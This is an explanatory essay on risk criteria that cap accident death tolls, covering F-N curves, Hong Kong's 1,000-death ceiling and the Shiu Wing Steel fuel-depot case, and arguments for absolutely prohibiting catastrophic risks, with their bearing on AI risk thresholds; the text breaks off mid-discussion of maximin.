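# Hard limits on accident size: risk criteria that make very large death tolls intolerable at any frequency, and what they imply for AI

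## How F-N charts judge large accidents, and what a ceiling adds

Risk criteria are the limits that regulators and companies use to decide whether a dangerous activity is safe enough to go ahead. Many of them concern chemical plants, fuel depots, dams and nuclear power stations, where one accident can kill many people who live nearby. Under most of these criteria, the more people an accident could kill, the rarer it has to be. A few also set a consequence ceiling, a number of deaths above which an accident is intolerable however rare it is. Hong Kong's government set its ceiling at 1,000 deaths.

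Such limits matter for AI because some of the accidents that AI researchers fear would kill millions or billions of people, and nobody has settled what level of risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) draws on older industries and recommends that AI companies define risk thresholds (limits on the likelihood and severity of harm). Companies would use these to help set capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do and are easier to test. A ceiling on deaths is an unusually blunt risk threshold, because it makes any death toll above a set size intolerable, however unlikely.

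### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills a particular person at a particular place. *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online textbook from TU Delft in the Netherlands, defines it as the probability of the accident multiplied by the probability that the person dies if it happens. Regulators can use this measure directly in planning rules. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *Hazardous Industry Planning Advisory Paper No 4* (2011) suggests a limit of one in a million per year for housing near a hazardous site, and half that for schools and hospitals. The housing limit cautiously assumes that residents are always at home.

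This kind of limit does not account for how many people die together. Suppose a tank explodes once in a million years and kills everyone within 300 metres. Each resident there runs a one-in-a-million risk of death a year, whether ten people live there or 5,000. But the societal risk, which is the risk that one accident kills many people, is greater with 5,000.

The usual reason for treating large accidents separately, even when each person's chance of dying is the same, is that the public reacts to them differently. TU Delft contrasts the loss of 1,000 people in one explosion with 1,000 separate deaths in traffic, and the New South Wales Department of Planning adds that a disaster can damage the public institutions responsible for preventing it. Public attitudes don't show that deaths in one accident are worse than the same number spread out. Damage to institutions is a real further harm,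 but a count of deaths doesn't measure it.

### Building the curve

The standard way to show societal risk is the F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. Both axes are logarithmic because both quantities span many powers of ten. In practice, as TU Delft's *Risk Curve* explains, analysts build the curve from a limited set of accident scenarios, because they rarely know the full probability distribution of deaths from which they could in principle derive it.

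Take an invented chemical depot on the edge of a town, with four scenarios. (10⁻⁴ per year means once in 10,000 years, 10⁻⁷ once in ten million.)

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency per year | F(N): this many deaths or more | Limit of 10⁻³/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic cloud over a housing estate | 2,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Explosion that reaches a factory next door | 200 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
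| Explosion that reaches the road | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fire at the gate | 3 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.111 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The fourth column adds up the frequencies, starting with the largest accident. Only the toxic cloud can kill 2,000 people, so F(2,000) is the cloud's frequency, 10⁻⁷. Either the cloud or the larger explosion can kill 200 or more, so F(200) is 10⁻⁷ plus 10⁻⁶. The same step gives F(30) and F(3). On the chart, these values form a staircase that can only descend to the right, because every accident that kills 2,000 people also counts as one that kills 200 or more.

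Multiplying each scenario's deaths by its yearly probability and adding the four results gives 0.001 expected deaths per year, or an average of one death per thousand years. This total equals the area under the curve on linear axes. The toxic cloud accounts for a fifth of the expected deaths.

### Testing it against a line

A criterion line marks the boundary above which a risk is unacceptable. Its general form is

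F(N) ≤ C/N^a

where C is the frequency allowed for accidents with one or more deaths, and a fixes how quickly the allowance shrinks. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −a. At slope −1, an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer; at slope −2, a hundred times rarer. TU Delft calls the shallower slope risk neutral and the steeper one risk averse.

A line of slope −1 is "neutral" only between single accidents, because any one accident exactly on the line carries the same expected deaths, C. But a site with many scenarios could touch the line at every value of N. If C is 10⁻³ and the largest accident kills 1,000 people, such a site would have about seven and a half times the expected deaths of a site with one accident on the line, and both would pass.

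The last column of the table compares the depot with a line with C = 10⁻³ and a = 1. The staircase is flat between steps while the line keeps falling, so each step comes closest to the line at its right-hand corner, at 3, 30, 200 and 2,000 deaths. The depot passes at all four points, by a factor of three to five. It fails against the Dutch line for industrial sites, which has the same C but a steeper slope of −2. By that standard, the depot's accidents with 30 or more deaths are ten times too frequent, and the 2,000-death accident is 400 times too frequent.

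An owner whose site passes the line may still have to reduce its risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) popularised a scheme with three regions, set out in its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. In between, people tolerate a risk for the activity's benefits, provided the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Three regions need two boundaries, as the risk-management company DNV notes in *Risk criteria* (2017), so an F-N chart of this type has two parallel lines. If the depot's lower line is 10⁻⁵/N, its whole curve lies between the two.

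The owner then has to keep reducing the risk until the expense and effort of reducing it further would be disproportionate. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes its definition of "reasonably practicable" from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which made the phrase narrower than "physically possible". Courts excuse the owner only if the money, time and trouble of removing the risk grossly outweigh the risk itself.

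The upper line is often flexible. Dutch authorities may approve a site that exceeds their line if they give reasons, and the New South Wales Department of Planning describes its societal lines as indicative and provisional. Even HSE allows an activity whose risk falls in the top region to continue for "exceptional reasons".

### Adding a ceiling

A consequence ceiling is a vertical edge on the chart. Stated formally, it replaces the single line with two conditions:

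- F(N) must stay below C/N^a for every N under N_max;
- F(N_max) must stay below f₀.

N_max is the maximum number of deaths, and f₀ is the cut-off frequency, below which the regulator treats an event as not credible and ignores it. With Hong Kong's values, N_max is 1,000 and f₀ is 10⁻⁹ per year, or one in a billion. The depot's only accident with 1,000 or more deaths is the toxic cloud, so F(1,000) is 10⁻⁷. The plain line allows a frequency of 10⁻⁶ at 1,000 deaths, so the depot passes by a factor of ten. It fails once the ceiling is added, because the limit drops to 10⁻⁹ and the same accident is a hundred times too frequent.

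The ceiling adds a sudden jump in the limit. An accident that kills 999 people may happen about once in a million years, but at 1,000 deaths the limit becomes a thousand times stricter. A steep slope can be just as strict at a given death toll. The Dutch line, for example, also reaches 10⁻⁹ per year at 1,000 deaths, but it falls gradually, so it tightens the limits on smaller accidents too.

The depot's owner could satisfy the ceiling by making the cloud more than a hundred times rarer, but also by getting the death toll under 1,000, even if accidents become more frequent. Suppose the owner replaces one large tank with ten small ones, a leak from any of them kills 900 people, and leaks become ten times as frequent. F(900) is then 10⁻⁶, just inside the line's limit of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, so the depot meets both conditions, but its expected deaths rise from 0.001 to 0.0017 per year. A regulator who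 adopts a ceiling therefore accepts, in some cases, more deaths on average in exchange for ruling out the largest accidents.

A ceiling still allows a very small frequency of accidents that kill N_max or more people. If it required F(N_max) = 0, a site could comply only if such an accident were impossible, for example because the tank held too little gas or nobody lived within reach. Safety valves and alarms would not count, since they make an accident rarer but not impossible. The New South Wales Department of Planning rejects criteria based on consequences alone for this reason, and because they would leave land idle unnecessarily, though it accepts that, in principle, qualitative criteria should limit the consequences of certain incidents. With a cut-off above zero, safeguards still count. *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong* (Hung and Lee, 2020), written by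 officials of Hong Kong's environment department, calls a frequency below one in a billion per year "effectively non-credible". This is a decision to disregard the remaining frequency, which may still be above zero.

A frequency floor works in the other direction. It is a level at which the criterion line turns horizontal, so that larger accidents need not be any rarer:

F(N) ≤ C/N^a or f_floor, whichever is greater.

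With a floor at 10⁻⁶, the depot's line would go flat at 1,000 deaths. If the toxic cloud could kill 200,000 people instead of 2,000, the depot would still pass. Without the floor, the limit at 200,000 deaths would be 5 × 10⁻⁹, and the cloud would be twenty times too frequent.

But a ceiling with a cut-off above zero also has a flat stretch. Because F never rises with N, the condition at 1,000 deaths is the only one that applies to larger accidents, so those with ten thousand deaths and those with ten million face the same limit of 10⁻⁹. The plain line, continued to the right, keeps falling and reaches f₀ at N = (C/f₀)^(1/a), which is one million deaths for these numbers. The ceiling is stricter than the line up to that point and laxer beyond it. No chemical depot will kill a million people, so the crossing hardly matters for the sites these rules govern.

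### Three readings for much larger accidents

These charts were drawn for industrial plants and their neighbours. The New South Wales chart's horizontal axis ends at 1,000 deaths, and that of the Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department's *Societal Risk Curve* (2007), drawn for disinfection facilities at a sewage works, ends at 10,000. Suppose an AI accident would kill 100 million people, and somebody could credibly put its frequency at 10⁻¹² per year. Applied literally, the ceiling would oddly leave this accident out of the judgement because its frequency is below the cut-off, just as it would leave out one with 1,001 deaths at that frequency. There are three other ways to interpret the rule for death tolls this large.

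One reading is that the ceiling is a prohibition, based on a conviction that some death tolls are unacceptable at any frequency above zero. The cut-off is then a practical concession for industrial sites, and it no longer applies when the toll is 100,000 times the maximum. Such an accident is unacceptable even at 10⁻¹². HSE comes close to this view when it writes that society regards some consequences as "too extreme, however small the likelihood", to justify exposing people to the hazard. But it says this in passing, while criticising pure cost-benefit tests, and gives no number of deaths.

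Extending the line means treating the ceiling as a local rule for land use and applying the underlying trade-off between deaths and frequency instead. With C = 10⁻³ and a slope of −1, the limit for 100 million deaths is 10⁻¹¹ per year. The AI accident passes at 10⁻¹² per year but would fail at 10⁻¹⁰, even though that frequency is below the cut-off. The result depends almost entirely on the slope, since a slope of −2 would lower the limit to 10⁻¹⁹ per year.

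On the remaining reading, the criteria give no verdict on accidents so far outside the range regulators wrote them for. Something similar already happens with levees. The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) uses a risk chart for them too, but in its 2019 guidance it singles out cases where a breach would kill 1,000 or more people on average and has a yearly probability of one in a million or less. Officials are to scrutinise these cases closely before deciding whether the risk is tolerable, because the methods for estimating such low probabilities are limited. The Corps still reaches a decision, but not from a point's position on the chart alone.

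## Hong Kong's 1,000-death limit: wording, reasons and use

Whether a ceiling on deaths works as a prohibition depends partly on its wording and partly on what officials do with sites that break it. Hong Kong's government has applied its 1,000-death ceiling for more than thirty years to oil terminals, chlorine stores, explosives depots and gas stores on housing estates.

### The interim and final guidelines

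The Hong Kong Planning Department, which publishes the current guidelines, calls a site a potentially hazardous installation if it stores at least a set quantity of a dangerous substance. The threshold is 25 tonnes for liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) and 10,000 tonnes for petrol, but an explosives factory qualifies regardless of how much it holds. Since December 1986, a government committee has coordinated the control of these sites and the land around them.

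The first risk limits were provisional. According to *The Environment*, a chapter of a government yearbook from the early 1990s, they were in use from 1988. Hung and Lee date their publication to early 1990. The limits allowed an installation to add at most 1 in 100,000 per year to any neighbour's chance of dying, and allowed an accident with 1,000 deaths at most once in a billion years. They applied to new installations, extensions of old ones and new buildings nearby, but not to an old depot with old neighbours.

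In 1993 the government replaced the interim guidelines with the version still in force. The new version kept the individual risk limit and the 1,000-death limit but extended both to existing installations. It also added a region to the chart between "acceptable" and "unacceptable", where the ALARP duty applies. The chart now has two sloping lines and a vertical one at 1,000 deaths.

Hong Kong is strict about how many people a single accident could kill, but its limit on individual risk is fairly loose. That limit is ten times the figure that New South Wales suggests for housing. The Planning Department compares it with the average risk of dying in a traffic accident, which it puts at about 1 in 10,000 per year.

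The Planning Department describes the vertical edge in words, as a line at 1,000 deaths that runs down to a frequency of one in a billion per year. It gives the sloping lines only as a drawing, without an equation. If the upper one follows 10⁻³/N, like the line used for the invented depot above, the limit drops a thousandfold at 1,000 deaths. The drawing makes the edge look more absolute than it is, because the frequency axis stops at 10⁻⁹ per year. The edge therefore reaches the bottom of the chart, which does not show the rarer accidents that the guidelines do not restrict.

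### Why Hong Kong drew the edge

Officials mainly cite crowding as the reason for the limit. Hung and Lee give a density of 6,880 people per square kilometre in mid-2019, and only about a quarter of the land is built up. If nearly everyone lives on that quarter, the density there is about 27,500, and a circle with a radius of 110 metres holds 1,000 people, so an explosion or a toxic cloud could reach the 1,000-death limit without spreading far.

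This explains why accidents with 1,000 deaths worried the government, but not why it chose 1,000 rather than 500 or 3,000. Density alone can't determine the number, since Hong Kong's landslide criteria use 5,000 for the same crowded city. Crowding also makes a ceiling more expensive, because the ceiling keeps land empty in a city that is very short of it.

The stated aim of the edge at 1,000 deaths is to avoid major disasters. When the government adopted the interim guidelines, the chapter *The Environment* in its yearbook for 1990 described a "risk aversion" approach, under which the acceptable frequency of accidents falls as their potential consequences grow. By that description, any falling line is risk averse, including the line of slope −1 that TU Delft calls neutral. The description therefore justifies the sloping part of the chart but doesn't explain the sudden drop at 1,000.

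Hung and Lee give a more practical reason for the 1,000-death limit, which they consider particularly important for keeping hazardous installations away from populated areas, and new housing away from installations. A fixed limit suits this purpose better than a sloping line. An owner who is slightly over a sloping line can often comply by adding a valve or an alarm that makes the accident somewhat rarer. But if the worst accident would kill 1,200 people, the owner may have to make it a thousand times rarer to comply with the fixed limit, and it could well be easier to store less gas or move the tank. Planners can also limit the number of people nearby.

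To do that, the Planning Department draws a consultation zone around each installation, up to a kilometre in radius according to Hung and Lee. Developers must submit any proposal that would bring more residents or workers into the zone, and the committee doesn't normally approve large ones. Officials may also rezone land, stop public housing projects that have no contract yet, or refuse a licence for a larger stock of the dangerous substance. For future installations, they look for remote sites with few people nearby and then watch for development that would make those sites unsuitable.

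### An absolute limit with an exception

Officials often describe the edge in absolute terms. In a briefing note for the public, Hong Kong's Director of Environmental Protection called it the "1000 fatality limit" and described the guideline as the most stringent in the world. Hung and Lee write that it serves to "prohibit" hazardous sites near populated areas. But in the same sentence that sets the edge at 1,000 deaths, the Planning Department ends it at a frequency of one in a billion per year.

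Hung and Lee's explanation of this point is confusing. They write that the low probability of such accidents "implies that it does not never occur", and then make an exception for frequencies below the cut-off. They add that the government wants to avoid major disasters "whenever possible", which is much weaker than "prohibit".

As worded, Hong Kong's rule is a very demanding frequency limit, not a ban. But officials justify the exception by treating a one-in-two-billion chance of 1,000 deaths as no chance at all, not by arguing that a gas supply is worth that risk. Someone could accept that reasoning and still hold that any real chance of such an accident, however small, would be intolerable.

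The Director's claim to have the world's strictest guideline is doubtful. As written, the Dutch line is just as strict at 1,000 deaths, and Hung and Lee note that the Netherlands uses the same cut-off frequency.

### What happens to a site that fails

An "unacceptable" result does not automatically close an installation. If an existing site can't meet the guidelines, the committee considers how to reduce the risk. The Planning Department's list of measures ranges from better equipment to rebuilding old public housing sooner than planned.

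The Hong Kong government's *GN for Hydrogen Installations* (2024), a guidance note that uses the same chart to assess the risk of hydrogen sites, is firmer. If a site falls in the unacceptable region, its owner should carry out all practicable measures "regardless of cost". Cost is therefore no reason for the owner of a site beyond the 1,000-death limit to reject a measure, though measures that nobody can carry out aren't required. In the ALARP region, the owner considers practicable, cost-effective measures and justifies the choice with a cost-benefit analysis. New installations should fall in the acceptable region, because they have fewer constraints and can usually lower their risk more cheaply.

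In the early years, environment officials saw the guidelines as a way to focus decisions rather than as rigid standards, and they wanted any decision to breach them to go to someone suitably senior. On that view, a sufficiently senior official could approve a breach of the 1,000-death limit.

### Counting to 1,000

The way analysts count deaths matters more at 1,000 deaths than anywhere else on the chart, because the limit drops so sharply there. The guidelines cover only people outside the installation, so an explosion that killed 950 neighbours and 100 of the site's own workers would count as 950 deaths and stay below the 1,000-death limit.

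The analysts also have to assume how many of the people within reach would die. In its guidance on hydrogen, the Hong Kong government tells them to assume that 95% of a typical building's residents are indoors. They then assume that a fireball kills everyone outdoors and 5% of the people inside the buildings it reaches. If a fireball covered an area with 10,000 residents, the modelled toll would be 475 deaths indoors and 500 outdoors. The total of 975 is just under the 1,000-death limit. If only 90% of the residents were indoors, the total would be 1,450. If a strong blast wave covered the same area, the modelled toll would be all 10,000, because the analysts assume that nobody survives above a certain pressure, indoors or out.

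For tall buildings, analysts start by counting people on every floor, which is reasonable for a large fireball but pessimistic for a flash fire that burns near the ground. If the results are "critical", they may use three-dimensional models to identify the floors that the accident would reach, and count only the people on those. This should make the estimate more accurate, but it can only lower the count, and analysts do it for sites that are close to failing and not for sites that pass easily.

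### How the guidelines gained legal force

The committee's controls are administrative and have no statutory basis, but the guidelines gained legal weight through the Environmental Impact Assessment Ordinance, which took effect in 1998. The law makes it an offence to build certain kinds of project without an environmental permit. To get a permit, a developer normally needs the Director of Environmental Protection to approve a report on the project's effects.

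The Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department's *Technical Memorandum on Environmental Impact Assessment Process* sets the rules for these reports. Developers must assess hazards to life if, and only if, risk to life is a key issue under the risk guidelines, and the memorandum reproduces the guidelines and their chart as the standard to meet. This extended the 1,000-death limit beyond the large installations it was designed for. According to the department's *Risk Management of Potentially Hazardous Installations*, the guidelines now also apply to projects that make, store, use or transport dangerous goods.

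How binding that made the chart was unclear until a steel company went to court over a fuel depot.

### The aviation fuel case

In 2002 Hong Kong's Airport Authority wanted to build an aviation fuel depot in Tuen Mun, next to a mill where Shiu Wing Steel processed and stored extremely hot metal. The plans called for four tanks at first and allowed for twelve, each 40 metres across, 29 metres high and able to hold 35,000 cubic metres of fuel. A containment wall 4.6 metres high would stand about ten metres from the tank nearest the mill. The steel company feared that a tank might burst and lose all its fuel at once, sending a wave over the wall and into the mill, where the fuel would ignite.

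The authority's consultants had considered this. They found records of sudden tank failures elsewhere and examined each known cause. Fuel would arrive at the temperature of the surrounding air, so the steel wouldn't crack from a rapid change in temperature. An automatic shutdown would prevent overfilling, inspectors would check the plates and welds, and engineers would monitor corrosion and ground settlement. The consultants thought only an aircraft crash could conceivably cause a really large spill, and the site wasn't near the flight path. They therefore modelled the loss of a tenth of a tank, roughly what would escape if the top ring of steel plates failed. At a meeting in April 2002, the Director's officials agreed that a total loss wasn't credible and that nobody needed to quantify it. The Director approved the report on 2 August and issued the permit on 28 August.

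Shiu Wing Steel challenged both decisions. It lost in 2003 and again in 2005, with one judge dissenting the second time, but won in the Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal in July 2006 (*Shiu Wing Steel Limited v Director of Environmental Protection*).

The dispute was about which accidents an assessor may leave out. The parties agreed that assessors could ignore fanciful scenarios, such as the attack by Martians that one of the lower court's judges had raised. The majority of that court had gone further and required numbers only for accidents that an expert would predict, expect or anticipate at the site. The Director's lawyer similarly argued that experts could use their judgement to drop a scenario they considered incredible.

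The Court of Final Appeal rejected this largely because of the chart. It noted that 1,000 deaths are unacceptable on the chart even at a frequency of one in a billion per year. No expert expects an accident that rare, so an assessor who counts only expected accidents can't tell whether a project meets the guidelines. By the same reasoning, the Court dismissed the department's practice of not calculating risks it already believed to be in the acceptable region, since nobody can know that a risk is in that region before calculating it.

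The judges also objected that the consultants had considered only known causes of tank failure, which in effect set the combined frequency of unknown causes at zero. Tanks elsewhere had burst, sometimes for reasons nobody had foreseen when they were built, and showing that each known cause is unlikely at a new site gives no information about the unknown ones. The Court thought it better to start from how often similar tanks have failed for any reason, then adjust that figure for the features of the new site.

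The available figures support the Court. A consultancy hired by the Airport Authority itself reported that published estimates for the sudden failure of a tank ranged from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ per year. Officials had called such a failure incredible, but these general estimates were 200 to 10,000 times the chart's cut-off for a single tank, and there could be twelve tanks. Modern tanks may well be safer than the estimates suggest, and not every burst tank would kill someone, but an assessment was supposed to account for both.

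An accident would probably not have reached the 1,000-death limit. The South China Morning Post's *Review sought over fuel facility 'danger'* put the mill's workforce at 300, so even if everyone there had died, the toll would have been well below 1,000. The case depended instead on the frequency cut-off. The government had extended the limit down to one in a billion per year to deal with the very largest accidents, and the Court relied on that number to decide how rare an event assessors must consider when far fewer lives are at stake.

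The Court also held that the Director could not depart from the technical memorandum without cogent reasons. The memorandum is not legislation, but the ordinance states that he "shall be guided" by it. The judges further held that he had no power to approve a report that didn't meet its requirements, whatever he thought of the report himself. The memorandum therefore constrains him much more than guidelines that a senior official may set aside after some thought. The Court ruled only on what a report has to contain and did not decide whether the depot was too dangerous.

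The court quashed the approval and the permit. The Airport Authority had warned that delay could force the airport to ration fuel, with serious economic consequences for the region. The judges examined the figures for fuel storage and deliveries, including interruptions caused by typhoons, and found too little evidence of a shortage. They added that if a proper assessment showed that the depot needed further safety measures, the resulting delay would have to be accepted.

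The delay was fairly short. The department's register for the project, *Permanent Aviation Fuel Facility for Hong Kong International Airport*, records that a new report was approved in 2007, and the government announced a new permit on 30 May that year in *Fuel facility environment permit granted* (2007). The steel company had won the right to have the risk quantified, but the depot still went ahead beside its mill.

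### Adding up the rarest events

Since the ruling, Hong Kong's assessors can no longer drop a scenario because it seems unlikely, as Hung and Lee explain. They must assess every event with a frequency above one in a billion per year. They may exclude events below that level, but if there are several, they must add up the frequencies and check whether the total still justifies leaving them out. Hung and Lee report that later assessments of explosives, chlorine containers and oil terminals have followed this approach strictly.

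The frequencies must be added up because analysts can describe the same accident as one event or as many. For example, a gas leak that would kill more than 1,000 people and has a frequency of 4 × 10⁻⁹ per year exceeds the ceiling by a factor of four. Risk models usually split a leak by wind direction, and under the government's hydrogen guidance analysts should use at least eight directions. If the wind is equally likely to blow in each of eight directions, and the gas would kill more than 1,000 people in every one, the leak becomes eight events of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year each, all below the cut-off. An analyst who discarded each event separately would conclude that the site had no accidents with 1,000 deaths.

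Even with this safeguard, somebody has to estimate the frequencies, and it is a separate question whether anyone can show that an accident is as rare as one in a billion per year.

### Has the edge changed anything?

A good test of the 1,000-death limit would be a project that satisfied the sloping lines, broke only that limit, and was then moved, made smaller or left with fewer planned neighbours as a result. The changes that Hong Kong's officials describe don't separate the limit's effect from that of the sloping lines.

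The clearest example of relocation is a government explosives depot that used to be on Stonecutters Island, near the urban area. In 1997 the government opened a replacement in caverns on Lantau Island, at a bay with no land access. The move greatly reduced the number of people an explosion could kill, which is what a limit on deaths should encourage. But Hung and Lee attribute the decision to safety in general and to the development value of the old site, and don't mention the 1,000-death limit.

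The Hong Kong government's *First Phase Development of the New Territories North* (2024) shows the 1,000-death limit in routine use. It assessed a planned development near the northern border that would bring more people close to an existing high-pressure gas pipeline. The development would also have its own sewage works, which would produce flammable biogas, and two filling stations selling LPG. The report calculated the combined risk for 2032, during construction, and for 2039, with all the planned residents and workers in place. Expected deaths rose from 1.76 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.53 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or from one death in about 57,000 years to one in about 40,000. Most of the increase came from the pipeline, where expected deaths more than doubled as the population around it grew.

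These totals are tiny, but the assessors couldn't tell from them alone whether the project met the ceiling. If all the expected deaths in 2039 came from accidents that killed exactly 1,000 people, such accidents would happen 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ times a year, which is 25 times the cut-off. The assessors therefore needed the whole F-N curve, which lay in the acceptable region in both years. They concluded that the project needed no further safety measures.

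The assessment was easier because the planners had already dropped the idea of developing a rock cavern after further study. The cavern would have involved explosives and brought the project within a kilometre of a water treatment works that stores chlorine. Without it, the project fell outside the works' consultation zone, and the Hong Kong government did not have to assess either the explosives or the chlorine. The scope of the assessment therefore depended on distance from the treatment works and not on the number of possible deaths.

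Hung and Lee's main evidence of success is the fall in the number of people exposed to an individual risk of 1 in 100,000 per year or more. The number fell from about 83,000 in 1987 to about 1,500 by 1995, rose to 8,000 around 1998 and 1999 because a growing population needed more chlorinated water, and reached zero in 2000. Hung and Lee credit the improvement to measures such as equipment that absorbs escaping chlorine and the relocation of oil and explosives depots.

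But Hung and Lee's count includes only people whose risk exceeds the individual limit, and a site can meet that limit while far exceeding the ceiling. An explosion that would kill 5,000 neighbours once in ten million years gives each of them a yearly risk of 10⁻⁷, a hundred times lower than the individual limit, so none of them would appear in the count. The same explosion is a hundred times more frequent than the ceiling allows.

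The Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department says all the installations are now within the guidelines, which include the ceiling. However, it attributes the main improvements to the ALARP requirement rather than the ceiling. These improvements include the chlorine absorbers, the relocations and the limits on housing near installations. They also include a change at some water treatment works, which now make chlorine on site as they need it instead of storing tonnes of it as a liquid. This largely removes the possibility of their worst accident, and the department presents it as a cost-effective way to reduce risk.

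## The case for absolute prohibition

Unlike Hong Kong's ceiling, an absolute prohibition has no exception for very rare events. Its defenders hold that some outcomes are so bad that nobody may take any chance of causing them, whatever the benefits. Most have in mind human extinction or the end of civilisation rather than an explosion at a gas depot. Their reasons differ, and several support something weaker than a ban.

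### Stakes that nobody may gamble

The philosopher Hans Jonas made the moral case for absolute prohibition. In his 1973 essay *Technology and Responsibility*, he wrote that earlier ethics took a fixed human condition for granted. Modern technology had changed that, because people could now destroy or remake humanity. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1984), Jonas responded to nuclear weapons, ecological damage and genetic engineering by proposing a new duty to act only in ways "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life" (quoted in *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas' works*, 2004). He also held that nobody may ever stake the "existence or essence of man as a whole" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*), which amounts to a limit that applies however small the probability of disaster.

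Jonas accepted that people constantly gamble with each other's interests, since nobody controls all the effects of an action. But he objected to risking everything others have for the sake of a gain. A statesman may risk a whole nation to save it from destruction, but not to make it more prosperous. Jonas thought the great ventures of technology aim at improvement, so they can't justify such a risk. He also held that humanity has an unconditional duty to go on existing, even though a person may risk their own life. The odds hardly matter on this view, because Jonas wanted people to treat even a doubtful possibility of such harm as if it were certain.

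An AI company might invoke Jonas's exception for rescue by saying that it needs more powerful systems to stop engineered pandemics, and so is averting a disaster rather than merely improving life. If that is true, humanity is at stake whether the company continues or stops, and Jonas's rule alone can't settle which it should do.

Nicholas Rescher, an American philosopher, came to a similar view in *Risk* (1983). He argued that some losses, such as losing a hair and losing one's health or freedom, are so far apart in size that no adjustment of the probabilities can balance them. A real chance of catastrophe is therefore unacceptable even when the odds are favourable. One objection is that people accept a tiny chance of death when they drive to the shops for something as trivial as a pint of milk. Rescher replied that people may treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, which gives his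 view a cut-off, as in Hong Kong.

The sociologist Charles Perrow also wanted to abandon some technologies outright, but for a different reason. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways operators can't foresee and are so tightly linked that one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add more parts that can interact.

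Perrow compared each technology's potential for catastrophe with what society would lose by doing without it. He would have abandoned nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and restricted genetic engineering and some kinds of shipping. He put chemical plants, which can kill thousands, in the group he treated most leniently, along with aviation and mining. He wasn't an absolutist, because his case against a technology depended on the alternatives and on his view that catastrophe was likely over time.

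### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, offer a mathematical argument. They define ruin as a loss from which there is no recovery, like that of a gambler who has lost everything and can't return to the table. For humanity, ruin means extinction or something equally permanent. Suppose an activity has the same chance p of causing ruin each year. The chance of surviving n years is then

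(1 − p)^n

If an activity has a one in a thousand chance of destroying humanity each year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century but only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years. However small the yearly risk is, the chance of survival shrinks towards zero if the activity never stops. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable. Jonas said something similar on moral grounds.

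The certainty depends on the hazard continuing at the same level. The table compares five invented hazards.

| Yearly chance of ruin | Survival after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 every year | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 0.001 at first, then 1% lower each year | 94% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.001 divided by the number of the year | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 |
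| 0.001 in one year only | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| One in a billion every year | over 99.999% | over 99.999% | 99.999% | 0 |

A civilisation can survive forever if its yearly chances of ruin add up to a finite total. In the second row they add up to 0.1, so about 90% of such civilisations would never be ruined. In the third row the hazard falls too slowly, so the total grows without limit and ruin is eventually certain. But the chance of ruin would take about 10³⁰⁰ years to reach one half, which is far longer than any government needs to plan for. The chance of ruin over a period that people care about is a better guide than whether it eventually reaches 100%, and by that measure a constant one in a billion per year is a very small risk.

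Taleb and colleagues anticipate the objection that a risk might be taken only once. They argue that if one such risk seems reasonable, the next will too, and people will keep taking them until they are ruined. This is a sensible warning about how people behave, but the conclusion doesn't follow logically. A society could limit the total chance of ruin it will ever accept and count each new risk against that limit, which a few "one-off" gambles would use up.

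Either pattern is possible with AI. If the first extremely capable system were safe and helped prevent dangerous successors, the hazard might fall quickly. But it could rise, since developers keep making systems more capable. If one generation of models had a 0.001 chance of causing ruin and the chance doubled with each of the next seven, the cumulative chance of ruin across all eight would be about 23%.

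The 2014 paper's second argument applies even to a risk taken only once. Taleb and colleagues call the harm of ruin infinite because it lasts for all future time. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero still gives infinity, which no finite benefit can outweigh. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* applies the same reasoning to the position that AI is too dangerous to create, borrowing it from Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of eternal reward should decide how a person lives.

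The argument that extinction would be an infinite harm depends most purely on the size of the harm, and it is the least convincing. Humanity will probably die out eventually, so the future it could lose is very long but finite. Treating the harm as infinite also makes risks impossible to compare. A one-in-ten chance of extinction and a one-in-a-billion chance would be equally bad, and nobody would have a reason to replace the first with the second. If refusing a technology leaves any chance of extinction, then refusing is infinitely bad too.

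Even if the ruin argument works, it doesn't support a ceiling at 1,000 deaths, because Hong Kong would recover from such an accident. Taleb and colleagues stress that destroying a whole system is far more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, since nothing is left to recover. An AI accident that killed 100 million people would therefore count as ruin only if it made recovery impossible. The argument supports a ceiling somewhere near the death toll that would end civilisation, but doesn't settle whether to set one lower.

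### Choosing by the worst case

The maximin decision rule leads to prohibition without treating any outcome as infinitely bad. People who follow it choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a government can license a technology that will either cure many diseases or kill everyone. If it refuses, the worst outcome is that the diseases continue, so under maximin it should refuse, whether the chance of killing everyone is one in two or one in a trillion.

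Followed everywhere, the rule is absurd. Someone with the offer of a much better job abroad would have to turn it down because the plane might crash. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner agrees, and in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006) he confines maximin to cases that meet three conditions, which he takes from John Rawls:

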